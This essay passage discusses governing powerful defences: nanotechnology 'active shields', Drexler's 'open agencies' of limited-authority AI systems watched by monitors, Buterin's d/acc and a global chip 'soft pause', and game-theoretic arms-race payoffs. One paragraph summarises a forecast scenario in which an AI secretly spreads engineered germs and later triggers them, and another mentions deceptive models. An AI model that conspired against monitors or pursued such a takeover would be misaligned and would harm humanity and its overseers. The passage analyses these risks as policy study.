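Phoenix proposed dividing the work among organisations with different values. He adapted the writer Jane Jacobs's distinction between traders and guardians, such as soldiers and police. Guardians may use force and deception, and should refuse to trade so that nobody can bribe them. Traders, such as companies, compete honestly to sell people what they want. Phoenix added a third group, identified by Pat Gratton, of people who share information freely, such as the programmers of the Linux operating system. He thought an organisation that tried to follow all three codes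 of conduct would lose sight of its purpose, so a nanotechnology administration would have to combine separate bodies with clearly defined jobs.

Foresight Institute's *Administering nanotechnology* adds that all of them should be included because any group left out will try to sabotage the process. This is sensible advice about gaining support, but it gives the companies and programmers no way to resist the guardians, who have all the weapons. Phoenix wrote that the nanotechnology police must be "incorruptible". He hoped that strict traditions would keep them so, but that is a lot to expect of people who can search any home and use force against anyone.

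The central controller would also be powerful without using weapons. If a country depended on nanofactories for food, medicine and electricity, whoever ran the controller could force that country to obey by threatening to switch the nanofactories off. Treder and Phoenix acknowledge this kind of danger in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, which lists worldwide oppressive governance among the possible results of molecular manufacturing, alongside war and economic collapse.

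The shield in the Foresight proposal has a better safeguard because each member keeps enough force to help restrain the others, but this also means the guardians could fight a war among themselves. The proposal also discusses how the plan might go wrong, including the fear that an active shield "is itself a permanent military takeover". The United States or China might be able to build a shield that respected privacy, but either could then build one without the restrictions. Moving to a balanced world would require both to give up a great deal of military power.

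They proposed a modest first step for present-day weapons. Every drone able to kill people would carry a recorder, and the footage of any death would become public after a delay of perhaps twenty years initially. Once countries had accepted the principle, they could negotiate a shorter delay. A twenty-year delay is too long to stop a coup, but it would establish that the owners of automatic weapons must eventually answer for how they are used.

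### What Drexler now proposes

Drexler has moved away from the leading force he described in 1986. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that very capable AI could be a collection of services, each performing a task of limited scope and duration, rather than a single agent with its own long-term aims. His main example was Google's machine translation, whose only goal, as a review on the blog Bayesian Investor explains, is to translate the next piece of text. Drexler later recommended organising such services into "open agencies" for important work.

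In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes how an agency might carry out a large project. AI systems would propose rival plans and criticise each other's, and people would choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialised systems, each with limited authority and a fixed budget, would then carry out parts of the chosen plan while monitors looked for problems. Drexler argues that systems with opposing jobs would find it difficult to conspire, so people would not have to trust any of them completely.

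This is Drexler's old advice to use different designs, now applied to AI. It gives less protection if a developer fills every role with copies of one model, since the copies may share a fault. Large language models have also proved much more general than a translation service. He replies that developers increasingly build systems from many components, and he still counts deceptive models among the real risks.

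Even if the agencies work perfectly, they don't solve the problem between countries, because a government with obedient superintelligent services would be more dangerous to its rivals. Drexler (2025), in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, argues that no government can be confident of winning such a race, because it cannot know how fast its rivals' methods will improve, what their spies have stolen, or how new weapons will perform in battle. If a government became confident anyway, a frightened rival might strike first. Drexler mentions high-altitude nuclear explosions, which could destroy the electronics in data centres without directly killing anyone.

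He therefore wants the great powers to deploy defences together while keeping their independence. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) illustrates their choice with rough numbers. These are the payoffs to one country:

| | Rival seeks shared defence | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| Country seeks shared defence | 95 | −100 |
| Country seeks domination | 100 | 100 or −100 |

Drexler expects AI to make everyone so much richer that a country would gain almost as much by sharing as by winning. If total resources grew a thousandfold, a country that had half of them and kept that share would be a thousand times richer. Taking 90 percent would make it 1,800 times richer, but few people would risk destruction for the difference.

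Drexler argues that well-informed countries would choose shared defence if they trusted each other. His numbers do not quite support this, because a country certain that its rival would cooperate could still get 100 instead of 95 by betraying it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would be better off cooperating.

Defences can remove the temptation. Suppose that a betrayal succeeds with probability s, and that failure costs the betrayer 100. Betrayal then pays only if

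100s − 100(1 − s) > 95

so s must exceed 97.5 percent. On these numbers the shared defence can be far from perfect and still keep the peace. But the result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If victory were worth 300, a 49 percent chance of success would be enough. Drexler himself concedes that his numbers may underestimate "the joys of crushing an adversary".

Inspection would help by exposing preparations for a betrayal. Drexler wants countries to agree on exactly what inspectors may see, so they can confirm the limits on a weapon without learning how it works. If a rival understood this offer and still refused it, Drexler would treat the refusal as a sign of possible hostility and expect other countries to arm, leading to the arms race he wants to avoid.

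Timing is another problem. Drexler expects secure software to come first, then better inspection, then enormous manufacturing capacity, and finally the mass deployment of defences. Factories could produce weapons before the shared defence was ready, which is the period of vulnerability that Bostrom feared in 2002. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) suggests that governments keep competing for now but prepare detailed plans to change course late. This is more realistic than expecting them to disarm immediately, but it leaves little time to test the defences.

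Drexler does not use the term "active shield" in these essays, but he still wants defensive machines with built-in constraints, and he still relies on the defenders having far more machines than the attackers. In his 1986 account, they would have this advantage because the leading force had suppressed its rivals, whereas in his recent work the rivals agree to the imbalance and verify it. The defenders would still need very intrusive powers, since his example of a defence against engineered plagues is AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere. He acknowledges that this sounds dystopian, and he expects AI to help control such power as well as exercise it.

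### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wanted defences that people could adopt without waiting for the great powers to agree. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" he called this programme "d/acc". The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. Like Bostrom's differential technological development, d/acc means speeding up protective inventions. Buterin worried more than Bostrom about who would control these inventions, and he favoured cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and secure software, which can protect people without giving anyone authority over them.

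Buterin used Switzerland to argue that defensive technology is good for freedom, since mountains have helped small communities there to resist conquest. Drexler had compared a shield to a mountain range in 1986, but most of Buterin's defences fit that comparison better than an active shield does. An air filter does not have to identify an enemy or decide to attack it, so it cannot attack what it is meant to protect, as Joy feared a shield might, though it cannot stop replicators from eating a forest either.

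In a January 2025 sequel, Buterin considered what to do if dangerous AI arrived before the defences. He first suggested making developers and users legally liable for harm. In case that was not enough, he proposed equipping the world's large AI chips with a "soft pause" button. The chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. Those bodies could withhold the signatures to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

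Even a strong supporter of decentralisation had thus arrived at a common switch for the whole world. He limited it by having the signatures authorise either every chip or none, so the three bodies could not use them to favour a friend or punish a critic, as the operators of Phoenix and of Treder's controller could. But they could still stop everyone's work, and a government might build chips without the switch.

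Buterin took the argument further in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), about the forecast that Alexander had helped to write. In the forecast's worst ending, an AI quietly infects most of humanity with engineered germs and later triggers them, much like Kurzweil's two-stage replicator attack. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the forecast gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. A world with that much new technology would presumably use some of it to protect itself. He noted that this argument is stronger if progress takes longer.

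The objection is valid against any forecast in which only the attacker improves. But better defences help only if the attacker does not control them, and in the forecast people have already handed much of the economy to AI. People would need other AI systems, from independent developers, to design and check their protection. New filters and vaccines also have to reach billions of people, while an attacker may need only one successful release.

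Other writers' arguments raise a deeper doubt about d/acc. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that weapons usually need less sophistication than the defences against them. Drexler, without mentioning Buterin, calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading, because the outcome also depends on how much each side deploys. A technology that favours defence between equals may fail against an attacker with a thousand times the resources. Buterin's programme could make disasters less likely at almost any level of technology, but it cannot guarantee protection against the worst weapons.

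AI developers tried something similar with computer security in 2026, when they gave selected defenders early or less restricted access to their strongest models. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities, and OpenAI's launch page describes plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. If freely downloadable models are about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, defenders have roughly that long to repair the weaknesses they find. A repair to widely used software can protect every country without a shared command, but many users install repairs late, and one company still decides who counts as a defender. The Buterin, Drexler and Foresight texts predate Astra's release, so none compares this practice with an active shield.

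### Covering the world without a common command

In 1997 Bostrom concluded that it would be unsafe to leave any sizable part of the Earth without an immune system. Separate owners could meet that condition if their territories together covered the planet and each kept its own defence working. Smallpox eradication shows that such cooperation is possible. Countries ran their own campaigns, the World Health Organization coordinated them, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supplied vaccine during the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

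Smallpox also shows how badly one participant can cheat. The Soviet Union was secretly producing the virus as a weapon, and other governments learned the scale of its biological programme only after defectors described it from 1989 onwards. The eradication campaign had years to find the last infected villages, but Kurzweil's imagined attack would leave 90 minutes. Neighbouring shields would therefore have to act automatically, under rules their owners had agreed beforehand.

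Those rules would have to ensure that each shield recognises the others' machines, or two defences could attack each other along a border. The varied designs Sandberg wanted would make it harder for one weapon to defeat every shield, but would also make recognition harder. The rules would also have to assign responsibility for protecting the oceans, the atmosphere and countries too poor or disorganised to maintain a shield. And if a government lets its shield decay, they would have to give its neighbours a right to enter before replicators spread from its territory.

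Voluntary cooperation would not be enough. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson suggest that if 99 percent of people keep to voluntary safety controls, civilisation can deal with the other 1 percent. But 1 percent of seven billion people is 70 million, and their warning about small groups implies that even one of those people might be too many. The shields' owners would have to be able to use them to compel people, and also be able to compel one another.

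The owners could share the defence without a common army if they agreed in advance that a certain majority may authorise action against a member, and each contributed its own forces. This arrangement would be looser than Gubrud's integrated security system, and no single member could act for the whole world. It would fail if one member became stronger than the rest combined, or if a majority turned the rules against a harmless minority.

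Bostrom might call a successful version of this arrangement a singleton, since he counted even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. The Foresight authors could accept the name and still object to the guardian they feared, one that no outsider could resist, because under their plan the members would keep the means to resist one another.
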